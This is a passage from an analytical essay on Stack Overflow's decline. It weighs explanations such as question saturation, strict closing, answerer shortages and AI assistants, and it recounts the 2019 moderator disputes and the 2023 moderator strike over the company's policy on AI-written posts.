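The strongest evidence besides timing comes from Ivan Srba and Maria Bieliková of the Slovak University of Technology, in a 2016 *IEEE Software* article that Motherboard reported on at length. They found that the share of questions that users or software deleted, or that nobody answered, rose from about 22 percent in 2011 to nearly 40 percent in 2014. Asking on Stack Overflow therefore became less rewarding in the years before the plateau. But the measure doesn't show how much of the rise came from strict curators and how much from a lack of people answering, so it supports Orosz only to the extent that curators were responsible.

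### How many askers could failed questions drive away?

Failed questions can reduce the total by discouraging the people who asked them. Suppose $N$ people ask their first question each month. After a question that goes well, the chance that someone asks another is $r$. A share $f$ of questions fail, and a failure lowers that chance by $\delta$. Once the site settles into a steady state, the number of questions a month is

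$$Q = \frac{N}{1 - r + f\delta}$$

This calculation uses $r = 0.5$, roughly in line with the finding that half of all users post only once, and raises $f$ from 22 to 40 percent, as in Srba and Bieliková's data. If a failure makes people 20 percentage points less likely to ask again, the total falls by 6 percent. If nobody whose question failed came back, it would fall by 13 percent. The earlier estimate was that getting no answer makes people at most about 7 points less likely to ask again, which gives a fall of only 2 percent.

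The model is crude because it treats all askers alike. If askers are more habitual ($r = 0.7$), the extreme case reaches 22 percent. The increase in failures that Srba and Bieliková measured also came before 2014, while the site was still growing. So failures would have had to rise about as much again after 2016 to explain the later fall.

Closing questions could therefore explain most of the fall only if it reduced $N$ by putting off people who never asked anything. This may have happened, since fear of negative feedback was one of the most common barriers in Ford's interviews, and some of the women interviewed had never posted. But a reputation for closing questions would have built up over years among people who don't appear in the data, and nobody has measured it.

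Stack Overflow permanently reduced the number of votes needed to close a question from five to three, apparently by the end of 2019. From November 2019 to February 2020, the number of new questions stayed within 2 percent of its level a year earlier, the mildest stretch of the decline since 2017. If easier closing drove people away quickly, the decline should have been steeper in those months. This is only rough evidence, because the company also doubled the points for question upvotes that November, which may have encouraged people to ask. The pandemic makes it impossible to follow the effect any further.

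The closest thing to a direct test came much later. In 2026 Stack Overflow said that its closing rules were made when contributions were plentiful and had stayed in place after they became scarce. After allowing opinion-based questions for about two months, it reported that fewer questions were being closed as opinion-based and more of them were being asked. People evidently respond to what a site allows. But allowing a new kind of question will almost always increase the number of that kind, and a site that had already lost nearly all its traffic is a poor guide to what happened in 2017. There seems to be no published causal estimate of how closing affects the total number of questions.

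### Had people run out of questions?

Saturation is inherent in Spolsky's plan of one page per problem, and a small rise in coverage could cause a large fall in new questions. If 90 percent of the problems that programmers run into already have an answer on the site, only the other 10 percent can lead to new questions. If coverage then rises to 93 percent, 7 percent are left, and new questions fall by 30 percent even though programmers run into just as many problems. The whole fall was about that size after allowing for deletions.

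Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 23 million questions up to September 2022, concludes that programmers had used up the universal questions. It found that questions with at least 10,000 views peaked between 2012 and 2014 and had almost disappeared by 2022. The average score fell from 65 for questions from August 2008 to nearly zero. The early slowdown in growth also fits this explanation, since yearly growth had already shrunk from 122 percent in 2010 to 25 percent in 2013, before the events of 2014.

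Much of that pattern would appear without any saturation, because a question from 2012 had ten years to collect views and votes, while one from 2022 had only a few months. A fair comparison would count each question's views in its first year. But age alone would make the oldest questions the most read, whereas the peak came four to six years after the launch, when the site had many more questions but had not yet reached its busiest year.

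Bill Karwin, who has used the site since 2008, argues in the comments under hopeseekr's figures that saturation does not explain the fall. If the common questions had already been asked, he says, a growing share of new ones should be duplicates, and the duplicate rate has risen far too little to account for the fall. But most people with a common problem probably search first, find the old answer and never post, so saturation can reduce questions without producing many duplicates.

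A better objection is that programming keeps changing, so new languages and tools should keep bringing new questions, even to a saturated site. jpluimers replies that few new languages have become popular in the last decade, with Go perhaps the last major one. Stack Overflow's *Comparing tag trends with our most loved programming languages* (2025) found that the number of questions about a language depended most on what people learning to code were using. That factor, search interest, activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and the language's popularity in the company's survey together explained 75 percent of the variation in the number of questions.

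That result suggests beginners drive the volume of questions. Beginners also have the most common problems, which are the most likely to have been answered already. The result doesn't show whether questions fell because existing answers covered more problems or because fewer learners turned to the site. Comparing old and new tools with similar numbers of learners could help separate the two explanations.

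If saturation caused the decline, people would also keep reading after they stopped asking. When Stack Overflow defended its traffic figures in 2023, a user replied that even if page views had dropped by only 5 percent, questions and answers were down by over 70 percent since May 2020, and accepted answers and upvotes by 60 to 80 percent. Saturation would explain the gap between reading and asking, but the loss of votes is harder to explain, since satisfied readers with accounts can still upvote. Part of the drop came after ChatGPT, however, so these figures are weak evidence about the earlier years.

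### Did the answerers give out first?

Srba and Bieliková attributed much of the trouble to the load on people who answer. They found that the number of good questions, judged by votes, had stayed stable while the total grew, so answerers had to look through more and more poor questions to find good ones. Users complaining on Meta blamed "help vampires", beginners who made no effort to learn, and "reputation collectors", who rushed to answer anything easy, often repeating an existing answer. The site depended on the people the article calls caretakers, who look for interesting questions and answer them well.

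They also found that the share of users who averaged at least one question and one answer a month fell from 15 percent to 5 percent between 2011 and 2014. Some of this decline comes from abandoned accounts piling up, which lowers the active share even when the number of active people doesn't fall.

They proposed designing the site more around answerers, so that experts would not see many variations of the same easy question, and spreading the remaining questions over the whole community instead of a small pool of experts. The first remedy is an alternative to the curators' approach to the same problem, because it doesn't require closing questions.

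Karwin's figure of 100 to 200 new questions a day for every person who regularly answered can't be right. In 2013 the site received about 11,000 answers a day, and Karwin estimates that he wrote only about ten on an active day. If nobody else wrote more than ten, at least 1,100 people were answering each day. That works out at six or seven new questions each, which is still a lot for people who mostly had jobs.

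*The Size Conundrum* found the same problem across the network. *The Size Conundrum* (2017) modelled how questions and answers grow with the number of users on each Stack Exchange site. In simplified form, if questions grow as $U^b$ and answers as $U^a$, where $U$ is the number of users, then

$$\frac{\text{answers}}{\text{questions}} \propto U^{\,a-b}$$

and the ratio falls with size whenever $a$ is smaller than $b$. This was the case on most sites, especially those with more than 500 active participants a month. Only five showed strong growth in answers per question as they got bigger.

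Stack Overflow did not recover as it shrank, which suggests that size was not its only problem. By jpluimers's counts, which include deleted posts, it had more than one answer per question until about 2018 and fewer than one from 2020 on, while the public count of questions was mostly falling. Answerers were therefore cutting back faster than askers. Simov Labs found that the share of questions with an accepted answer fell from 85 percent in 2008 to 23 percent in 2022, though some recent askers may not have accepted one yet.

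Something similar happened on the network's site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that people with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5 percent of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Experts may have left, or newer members may have answered more. The share of answered questions that had an accepted answer was also falling, which makes it more likely that experts left.

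The shortage of answerers began before ChatGPT, but it is less clear that it reduced asking by much. The model above gives a small effect for people who get no answer, and in 2020 questions rose by over a quarter in three months even though answers were already scarce. The shortage may matter more when people decide where to ask next time, if they have somewhere else to go.

### Rivals and a product that stood still

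Orosz's January 2025 article names several rivals to Stack Overflow. He writes that programmers began joining groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram around 2020, and that asking questions there was much more relaxed. One of his readers, Patrick Burrows, adds that young programmers prefer to learn from videos and that Stack Overflow never offered video answers. jpluimers points to discussions on GitHub, where people can question a tool's developers directly. Reddit's programming forums are another obvious destination.

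None of these sources gives figures for questions that moved from Stack Overflow to a rival. Questions were already dropping by 11 percent a year in 2018, two years before the move to chat groups that Orosz describes, so that move can explain only part of the fall. The move to video could have started earlier, and it would reduce questions much as saturation does, by answering people before they post. Private chat groups are hard to count, but GitHub discussions are public, so a researcher could check whether Stack Overflow questions about a tool fell faster after the tool's developers opened their own forum.

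Orosz also argues that the product stopped innovating. Karwin similarly complains that the founders lost interest and had no plan for handling so many questions. Atwood left around 2012, and Spolsky stepped down as chief executive in 2019. These criticisms probably describe the company accurately, but their effect is almost impossible to test separately from the other explanations, because a better product might have attracted answerers, kept up with rivals or made having a question closed less unpleasant. The surge in questions in 2020 at least shows that the old product didn't stop people from asking when they suddenly needed help.

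### Did other sites fall too?

If closing questions caused the decline, sites that close them less readily should have declined less. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares posts on Stack Overflow since early 2016 with posts on its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites. Stack Overflow diverges markedly from the others only after ChatGPT's release, which is some evidence against a cause specific to its curators. But the study was designed to measure the effect of ChatGPT, and it puts all the sites on a common scale, which can hide moderate differences in the earlier trend. It also doesn't compare the sites' closure rates.

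Users of the network's software engineering site closed most new questions in late 2015. The site was also one of the five in *The Size Conundrum* where answers per question rose strongly with size. Curators could take this as evidence that strict closing protects answerers. The rise may also come from how questions were counted, since closing stops new answers and leads to deletion, which removes many unanswered questions from the data.

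A researcher could make the missing comparison without much difficulty, because the network's public query tool covers deleted questions as well as surviving ones. They could take each site's closure rate from 2013 to 2016 and check whether the strictest sites had lost the largest share of their questions by November 2022. Sites differ in subject and age, so changes in closing rules at individual sites would be better evidence than average rates. Until somebody does this, general accounts of the decline have little evidence behind them. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that AI accelerated the decline but was not its only cause, and the monthly counts support this. But the sign of earlier trouble they cite is a round of layoffs in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared.

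### How much each explanation can carry

A rise in deletions could explain about 7 percentage points of the 38 percent fall in the public count, if the deleted share grew as much as the pandemic peak suggests. Saturation could explain most of the remaining 31, because a small improvement in coverage would be enough to cause a fall of that size, and saturation also fits the slowdown that began before 2014. Saturation's share is a judgment rather than a measurement, and a change in where beginners learn would look much the same in the data.

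Closed, deleted and unanswered questions could plausibly have reduced the total number of questions by 2 to 6 percent by discouraging the people who asked them, and perhaps by 13 percent on extreme assumptions. Closing accounts for only part of that reduction. Its effect on people who never dared to ask could be larger, and the popular explanation could still be mostly right only if it was. Rivals probably mattered little in 2017 and more after 2020, when the fall resumed slightly faster. Weak investment in the product can't be assigned a separate share of the fall because it would have worked by making the other problems worse.

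## Who left after ChatGPT, and who stayed?

By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Stack Overflow had already lost nearly half of the monthly questions it received at its peak in March 2014. In the four years since, it has lost almost all the rest.

### Down to about a thousand questions a month

The first four figures below come from *Stack Overflow Is Dead*, an article by the software contractor TMS Outsource that draws on the public database. The last comes from *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site Huxiu.

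| Month | New questions | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 108,563 | |
| December 2023 | 42,716 | −61% |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | −40% |
| December 2025 | 3,862 | −85% |
| July 2026 | 1,304 | −66% in seven months |

PPC Land's count for July was 1,442, and deletions between the two counts probably account for the difference. Deletions also explain why reports disagree about 2025. DevClass put that year's fall at 78 percent, apparently by comparing a fresh count for December 2025 with a count for December 2024 that a year of deletions had reduced. A fairer comparison uses counts made a few weeks after each month, and it gives a fall of 85 percent.

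In late October 2026, a claim spread that the site was getting fewer than 1,000 questions a month. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written by an AI program, traces the claim to a chart that reached the front page of the forum Hacker News on 28 October. The post doesn't give the month of the chart's last point. If it was October, the count was incomplete, and 999 questions after 28 days would become about 1,100 by the end of the month. The safest figure for now is therefore about a thousand a month. The fall also seems to have slowed, since the site received about 42 questions a day in both May and July.

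The steepest fall came in the third year after ChatGPT's release. Huxiu blames AI assistants built into code editors, because a programmer who gets a fix while typing has no question to post. The timing fits this explanation, but a shrinking site also loses askers because fewer people are there to answer.

The company responded to claims that it was dead in a blog post on 29 October, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. Its senior vice-president for community argued that developers now reach its answers by other routes, and that critics wrongly take this as proof that the answers, or the company itself, are gone. The post lists the company's other work: a knowledge base for businesses, the use of its answers to train AI models, and a new exchange where AI agents share solutions. Its chief executive had already complained, in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't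 even notice it*, that people who cite the chart of falling questions know little about the rest of the business.

All of this may be true, but it doesn't contradict the numbers, because the company can do well while people leave the public site, which its members help to run.

The reply also cites the company's latest developer survey, which had 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow (2026)). In it, 64 percent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. According to Hermes, 29 percent said they asked fewer questions overall. That figure could be consistent with a fall of 99 percent, because many programmers read the site without ever posting, and the 29 percent could include most of the people who used to ask.

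### Did the experts leave, or the newcomers?

Two recent studies seem to disagree. According to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months. After generative AI tools spread in 2022, high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate. Less established users tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

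Du, Li and colleagues, of Beijing Normal University, studied seven other Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives their results for newcomers.

| Sites | Newcomers active a year later, before ChatGPT | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
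| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

Retention of the most active users, those with at least ten recorded interactions, did not change significantly on any group of sites. On the AI and Data Science sites it went from 57.7 to 54.1 percent.

Du and colleagues conclude that newcomer retention fell more on sites where answers were easier for AI to produce and for users to check. That is right in percentage points. In relative terms, though, retention fell slightly more on Cooking and Travel than on Statistics, Physics and Chemistry, so the pattern depends mainly on the two sites about AI and data.

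Part of the conflict between the studies comes from confusing how fast a group's departure rate rose with how high it was. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of newcomers leave every month, while the experts' monthly rate climbs steadily from 2 to 6 percent over a year. The experts' rate has tripled and the newcomers' hasn't changed, yet 61 percent of the experts remain at the end of the year, compared with 28 percent of the newcomers. Neither study found that experts had become more likely to leave than newcomers.

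The studies disagree about whose behaviour changed, but they covered different people. Ching's sample comes from Stack Overflow, which Du and colleagues left out. Ching sorted people by reputation, while Du and colleagues used recent activity. Someone with 50,000 points may post only twice a year, while someone with ten interactions on the Data Science site may have hardly any points. Ching's less established contributors had already begun contributing, so they were not new arrivals. Both findings can therefore be true, but neither necessarily holds on the other study's sites.

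Ching argues that experts leave because AI makes their answers hard to tell from anyone else's, which he calls signal compression. This explanation is less certain than his finding, because activity records don't show why people stopped. People who mainly answer questions also had 61 percent fewer to answer by the end of 2023, which could have driven many of them away even without signal compression. If the 17 months ran into the middle of 2023, they also overlapped with the volunteers' strike against the company.

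The core that "barely moved" in the other study also needs care. Each regular was about as likely to stay as before, but the number of regulars fell. The connected core of the Data Science site went from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024. If $N$ newcomers arrive each year, a share $s$ of them join the core, and a share $r$ of the core stays from one year to the next, the core settles at

$$C = \frac{Ns}{1-r}$$

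Lowering $r$ from 57.7 to 54.1 percent shrinks the core by 8 percent. If $s$ falls in proportion to newcomer retention on the AI and Data Science sites, that change alone shrinks the core by 48 percent, even if as many newcomers arrive as before. So a site can lose most of its regulars without driving many of them away. However, these sites began declining before ChatGPT. Du and colleagues measure their 80 percent drop in activity from a peak in 2020.

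Evidence from the first months after ChatGPT's release is also split. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that Burtch and others found the decline concentrated among newer users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent within six months and found similar drops among more and less experienced users.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) finds that many Stack Overflow users who mainly consumed answers stopped writing them after ChatGPT came out. Of the 7,308 in this group who had answered before the release, 4,506 stopped. The average number of answers per user still rose, because those who left had written only 1.83 each. Another 611 people started answering and wrote 2.36 answers each, which replaced less than a fifth of what those who left had contributed.

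Some of those who stayed also changed how they wrote. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) follows 9,573 regular authors who wrote at least three answers in each of the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Words typical of AI-written text became more common in their answers, and more so on sites with a lot of code, although only one of the measures was statistically significant. They may have pasted in AI answers, used AI to polish their English, or picked up the vocabulary themselves. Counting the accounts that kept posting can therefore overstate how much human effort remained.

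### Harder questions, but far fewer of them

In its reply, the company also says that developers report asking more advanced questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found support for this in one sense. They sampled 30 Python-related questions a day for five years, 54,600 in all, and had an AI model label each as basic, intermediate or advanced.

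| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% |

(Neither column adds up to exactly 100, probably because the paper mixes averages with values for single weeks.) The code in the questions also became more complex, with more possible paths through it. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* (2026) likewise finds that people now bring harder problems to the site.

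But these are shares of a total that was collapsing. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, basic questions fell from about 36,000 in November 2022 to about 260 in December 2025. Advanced questions, the kind that supposedly survived, fell 87 percent, from about 16,000 to 2,100. Even if every question in December 2025 had been advanced, the site would have received fewer than a quarter as many advanced questions as in November 2022.

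The most natural explanation for the change in shares is that AI answers easy questions best. The Staging Ground, open to all new askers since June 2024, may also have contributed, because the first-time questions it holds back are the most likely to be basic. Deletions would have a similar effect.

Han and colleagues also argue that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely on popular subjects, where AI models had plenty of training data, but their estimates don't differ much between popular and unpopular tags. After the release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions dropped by 0.13 percentage points for the most used fifth of tags and 0.11 points for the least used fifth. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the least used tags make up about 0.2 percent of all tagging, so there were very few questions to measure. Their comparison of 30 programming languages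 is better evidence for the claim, since the more widely used languages had sharper shifts.

### Why did Reddit hold up?

People kept asking strangers for help on some sites. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, tax and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities of similar size. From December 2021–May 2022 to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities (95 percent confidence interval −3.4 to about 14 percent).

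They then ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. For the advice communities, the average result was close to zero, as expected. In communities that answer questions out of curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, posts fell by 18 percent after the release. But they had been falling by about as much every year for at least five years, so the drop is not evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

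AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones. Using detection software, Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the AI-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. A difference of about 5 points would have been needed to hide even an 8 percent fall, though the upper end of some of their estimates exceeds that.

The main result covers only the first six months. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, posts in the advice communities rose by 24 percent relative to the controls. During that time, however, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began showing AI summaries above its search results, so the increase can't be attributed to AI. It does make a large decline after those first six months unlikely.

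Burtch, Lee and Chen had already found no decline in Reddit's developer communities, which they attributed to the stronger social bonds there. If bonds protect a community, those where people seek sympathy should have done better than those where they seek facts. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate a fall of about 2 percent for communities devoted to subjects such as grief and relationships, compared with the 5 percent rise for advice communities. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero, and the two types were already diverging so much before ChatGPT that the researchers decline to interpret the gap between them. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that social ties protected Reddit, though it does suggest that a community could keep its questions, at least at first, without offering much beyond information.

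The study doesn't measure how these communities treat newcomers either, so a warmer welcome remains a speculative explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that AI was unusually good at programming early on, programmers can test its answers at once, and only a few of the 26 communities are about programming. Ibrahim and Zaki also suggest that, because of strict posting rules, people with borderline questions ask an AI model instead. Gating would then be part of the explanation, but more because of the rules for questions than because of how members treat newcomers.

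### The ladder after the collapse

Stack Overflow kept the same reputation thresholds for closing, editing and deleting posts while the number of new questions collapsed, so changes to them can't have caused the drop. But the existing thresholds may have made people more willing to leave once they had an alternative.

The seven sites in the study by Du and colleagues all use the same reputation system, but activity fell by about 80 percent from its 2020 peak on the AI and Data Science sites and by about 40 percent on Cooking and Travel, which gives some idea of how much the subject matters. Even 40 percent is a large fall for subjects where AI had less to offer, and Reddit's advice communities had no such fall. Something the whole network shares, possibly its strict format, may have reduced questions on every site, but the periods and subjects differ too much for a firm conclusion. A better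 comparison is between the 88 sites that kept their low beta thresholds and full-threshold sites on similar subjects. If high thresholds drove askers away, the low-threshold sites should have lost fewer questions after 2022.

Because of the collapse in new questions, hardly anyone new can now earn the power to close questions, though nearly everyone who earned it earlier still has it. If each of the 1,304 questions from July 2026 got one answer, worth 8 to 17 points to its author (the range Jiang's figures imply), all the new answers together would earn 10,000 to 22,000 points. That is enough to take three to seven people from zero to the 3,000 points needed to vote to close. The same calculation for November 2022 gives roughly 290 to 615 people.

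## How much power did the volunteers have against the company?

High-reputation users kept their powers over posts while Stack Overflow shrank, but the company decided which rules they enforced. Between 2019 and 2023, it changed several of those rules without asking the volunteers. Those who objected could complain on Meta, leave, or stop working, and at various times they did all three.

### The licence and the removal of Monica Cellio

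Relations between the volunteers and the company were poor before the worst quarrel began. The company had removed a list that pointed visitors to popular Meta discussions. According to a timeline from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, Chipps defended the decision by saying that employees had panic attacks and nightmares when they knew they would have to post on Meta.

On 5 September 2019 the company moved all posts to a newer version of their Creative Commons licence. Both versions let anyone copy and adapt a post, even commercially, if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. The two versions are similar, but members had contributed their older posts under the old one, and many doubted that the company could change the licence without the authors' consent.

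Later that month the company removed Monica Cellio, a volunteer moderator on several of its sites. She had raised concerns about a draft revision of its code of conduct, which would cover people's preferred pronouns. In her account, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Exchange Removes Moderator For Preferred Pronouns Policy*, an employee assumed that she would break a rule the company had not yet published. A Server Fault member's summary, *Part 1*, says she was widely regarded as an excellent moderator. About 20 of the network's 600 or so moderators resigned or stepped back in roughly a month, some over other policy changes. The Meta post *Firing mods and forced relicensing* treated the licence and the removal as one problem and asked whether the company still wanted to cooperate.

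In early October Stack Exchange apologised and promised that members would be involved in decisions, "not just informed after decisions have been made". It said it would share a second draft of the code on Monday 7 October. The new code was in force by that Thursday, which left members only three days to influence it. Stack Overflow's *Iterating on inclusion* (2019) warned that the company would remove anyone who wilfully kept breaking the code, including moderators.

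The prospect of a lawsuit probably helped Cellio more than her standing on the sites did. She wrote in *Stack Overflow is doing me ongoing harm; it's time to fix it* that she had tried every private channel she knew of short of going to court. She raised $25,314 for legal action, and in December the two sides settled. In its statement, which appears in Slashdot's *Stack Exchange Apologizes, Offers 'Possible Reinstatement' To Moderator Removed Over Pronouns Policy*, the company accepted that she had not acted with malice but said she had misunderstood the code. By then the company had drawn up a process for reviewing and reinstating moderators, which members discussed in *Feedback post* (2019).

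In January 2020 the company dismissed two of its longest-serving community managers, Josh Heyer and Robert Cartaino, and Ericson left around the same time. Community managers relay complaints and explanations between the company and its volunteers, so moderators lost people they knew and trusted. The company promised in writing that moderators would review new policies before they took effect. It also set up a moderator council, which was defunct by mid-2023.

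### One instruction, two versions

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, some of Stack Overflow's moderators banned AI-written posts as a temporary measure (Stack Overflow, *Policy*, 2022). The company supported them at first and let them suspend people for 30 days on a first offence.

On 29 May 2023, the company changed its policy in a private message to moderators, which Stack Exchange (2023) published two months later. It told them to stop suspending people for AI-written content and to decline reports based on detection software or intuition. The only evidence they could accept was an author's voluntary admission, which they were not allowed to ask for. Leftover chatbot phrases, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting bad answers, as long as they gave answer quality as the reason.

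The next day the company published a milder version, in which it asked for a very strict standard of evidence in suspensions and didn't mention the admission rule. Readers could easily conclude that moderators could still delete AI-written posts, but a moderator on the network's Unix site said staff had privately ruled that out too. Moderators were not allowed to explain the difference, so to other users they would have seemed to be neglecting a ban that was still officially in place.

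### Were moderators suspending innocent people?

The company said it acted because detection software was unreliable. In its tests, detectors labelled 32 percent of posts from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered the figure to about 12 percent. How much harm this would do depends on which posts people check. If a share $b$ of the checked posts are AI-written, and the software catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human ones, then the share of flagged posts that humans wrote is

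$$\frac{(1-b)f}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

The company estimated that about 2.5 percent of Stack Overflow's answers were AI-written in early 2023. If detection software caught every one of those but also wrongly flagged 12 percent of human-written answers, 82 percent of the flagged answers would be human-written. If moderators ran the software only on suspicious answers, half of which were AI-written, that share would be 11 percent. The strikers later insisted that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions, in which case the software's error rate is weak evidence of how often the moderators were wrong.

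In June the company's vice-president for community, Philippe Beaudette, tried to estimate the moderators' error rate indirectly in *GPT on the platform*. Among people who posted three or more answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4 percent before the ban to 6.6 percent after it. If all the suspended people had used ChatGPT, Beaudette reasoned, the site should have been receiving at least 330 AI-written answers a week, but the company's measure found fewer than 100. That measure relies on the drafts the site saves whenever a writer pauses, because someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves few of them.

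The argument has several gaps. People who edit an AI answer after pasting it in leave more drafts, so the measure can miss them as they become more careful. Anyone who posts a series of AI answers also counts as a frequent answerer, so a correctly enforced ban would raise suspensions in this group. Beaudette suspected that wrongful suspensions had contributed to a 42 percent fall in the number of frequent answerers. But Beaudette also told IT Brew that suspensions had jumped among people with little or no earlier activity, and suspending newcomers doesn't explain why established answerers left.

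A more serious worry is that moderators may have been biased against non-native English speakers. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many of these suspensions as expected from their share of activity, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. People in some countries may have used ChatGPT more, as one commenter pointed out. But the company also cited research in which detectors misclassified 45 to 80 percent of writing by non-native English speakers, and moderators could have learned the same bias from the software.

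The company's best argument was that when users appealed suspensions for AI-written posts, staff often couldn't verify the moderator's decision from the record, as they nearly always could in other cases. Users also had no good way to prove they had written their posts themselves. That is a strong reason to limit suspensions, even though the company admitted it could not list any actual mistakes because it had no reliable way to recognise one. It could have asked moderators to judge a mixture of ChatGPT's answers and answers from before its release, without telling them which were which. A test of their ability to spot AI-written posts became part of the settlement in August, too late to prevent the damage.

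### What the strikers stopped doing

The strike began with an open letter on 5 June 2023. Basheer reported in *Breaking News* that moderators and other users stopped handling flags, closing and deleting posts, and working through review queues. Volunteers also switched off a bot that finds spam.

DevClass counted 113 of the network's 538 moderators among the letter's signatories, roughly six times as many as had stepped back in 2019. The letter had over 1,100 signatures by 9 June and more than 1,600 by August. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, the company described the strikers as a small number of moderators (22 percent). Mithical, a moderator who helped write the letter, replied that the strikers included most of the network's busiest teams.

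Mithical also said that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more, but one user said in July that the strike was invisible outside Meta. Both could be right, because work piles up much faster on Stack Overflow than on a small site. The company's records of flags and review queues would show how much disruption the strike caused.

Within days the dispute had widened. The company normally published a copy of its database every three months, and Correa and Sureka had used these copies, but it did not release the one due in June. Jody Bailey, the company's technology chief, said it wanted to stop AI developers from misusing the data. The strikers answered that they had written their posts for anyone to reuse, and they made the return of the copies a condition for going back to work. In *The data dump diversion* (2023), Ericson doubted that withholding the copies would achieve much, since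 AI developers already had the older posts and could collect new ones from the site. The company gave in to the demand for the copies before the end of the month.

### The August agreement and what became of it

The strikers elected three moderators, who negotiated with three employees for several weeks on a private chat server that neither side fully controlled. They published the results in a post on 2 August. The company formally accepted them on 6 August, according to the post's edit history (*Moderation strike*, 2023). The strike ended the next day, after moderators on the strikers' chat server voted 50 to 0 to stop.

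| What the company agreed to | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Moderators can remove a post that shows one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones | Kept; Stack Overflow's ban was still in its rules in July 2026 |
| Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network | Hard to check from outside |
| Staff can't order moderators to act against users without a public policy behind the order | Hard to check from outside |
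| Moderators can vote that the company has broken its agreement with them | Procedure in place by July 2024 |
| The copies of the data stay free | Partly kept, with new restrictions |

The volunteers clearly won the dispute over AI-written posts. When Stack Exchange withdrew the May instruction, Beaudette called it "obviously flawed in a number of ways" and apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. But the signs that count as evidence of AI writing are secret, at the moderators' own request, so that people can't learn to avoid them. The strikers had objected to a hidden rule, yet the settlement left suspended users unable to read the criteria used against them. Users can now at least learn from the public policy that a hidden list exists.

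The vote on the company's conduct is a weak safeguard. Under the provisional figures, at least 20 percent of moderators had to vote, and 90 percent of those voting had to agree. With 541 moderators, the minimum turnout was about 108, nearly as many as had joined the strike and twice as many as had voted to end it. If the vote went against the company, it would have to reverse its action and apologise. Stack Exchange published the procedure in July 2024, with Beaudette designated to receive challenges.

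The promise about data held up worst. In July 2024 the company stopped sending the copies to the Internet Archive, an independent digital library, and began offering them only through its own sites. It had recently made deals with Google and OpenAI. Heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* quotes a member's complaint that the company was still selling the data and only wanted to stop AI companies from getting it free. Members discussed one of the conditions under Stack Exchange's *Announcing a change to the data-dump process*. It barred downloaders from sharing copies without permission, but volunteers shared them anyway. One of their uploads, *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, warns that the company began adding false data to the copies in mid-2025, although the December copy seemed clean.

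In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) take a fairly hopeful view of the strike. Governmentality is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for how an authority steers people's conduct, here through rules, procedures and software. They argue that moderators turned the site's own features against the company, and that the settlement changed both its procedures and its technology. Their argument fits the rules on AI-written posts better than it fits the copies of the site's data, because moderators apply the rules every day and could refuse to do so again, whereas the copies come from the company's servers without moderators' involvement.

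### Had trust gone before ChatGPT?

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) examines how the conflict built up, using 2,070 messages from 15 discussions on Meta and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Its main finding is that members had lost trust in the company well before the dispute over AI. People kept bringing up Cellio's removal. One former moderator thought the same AI policy would not have led to a strike in 2015. A former community manager recalled losing track of what employees were allowed to discuss with members, and eventually saying nothing.

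Wu and colleagues use economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 theory to explain what members did next. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps them arguing for longer before they leave. Complaints also carry more weight when the people making them have somewhere else to go. A strike falls between exit and voice, since strikers withdraw their work but still hope to return.

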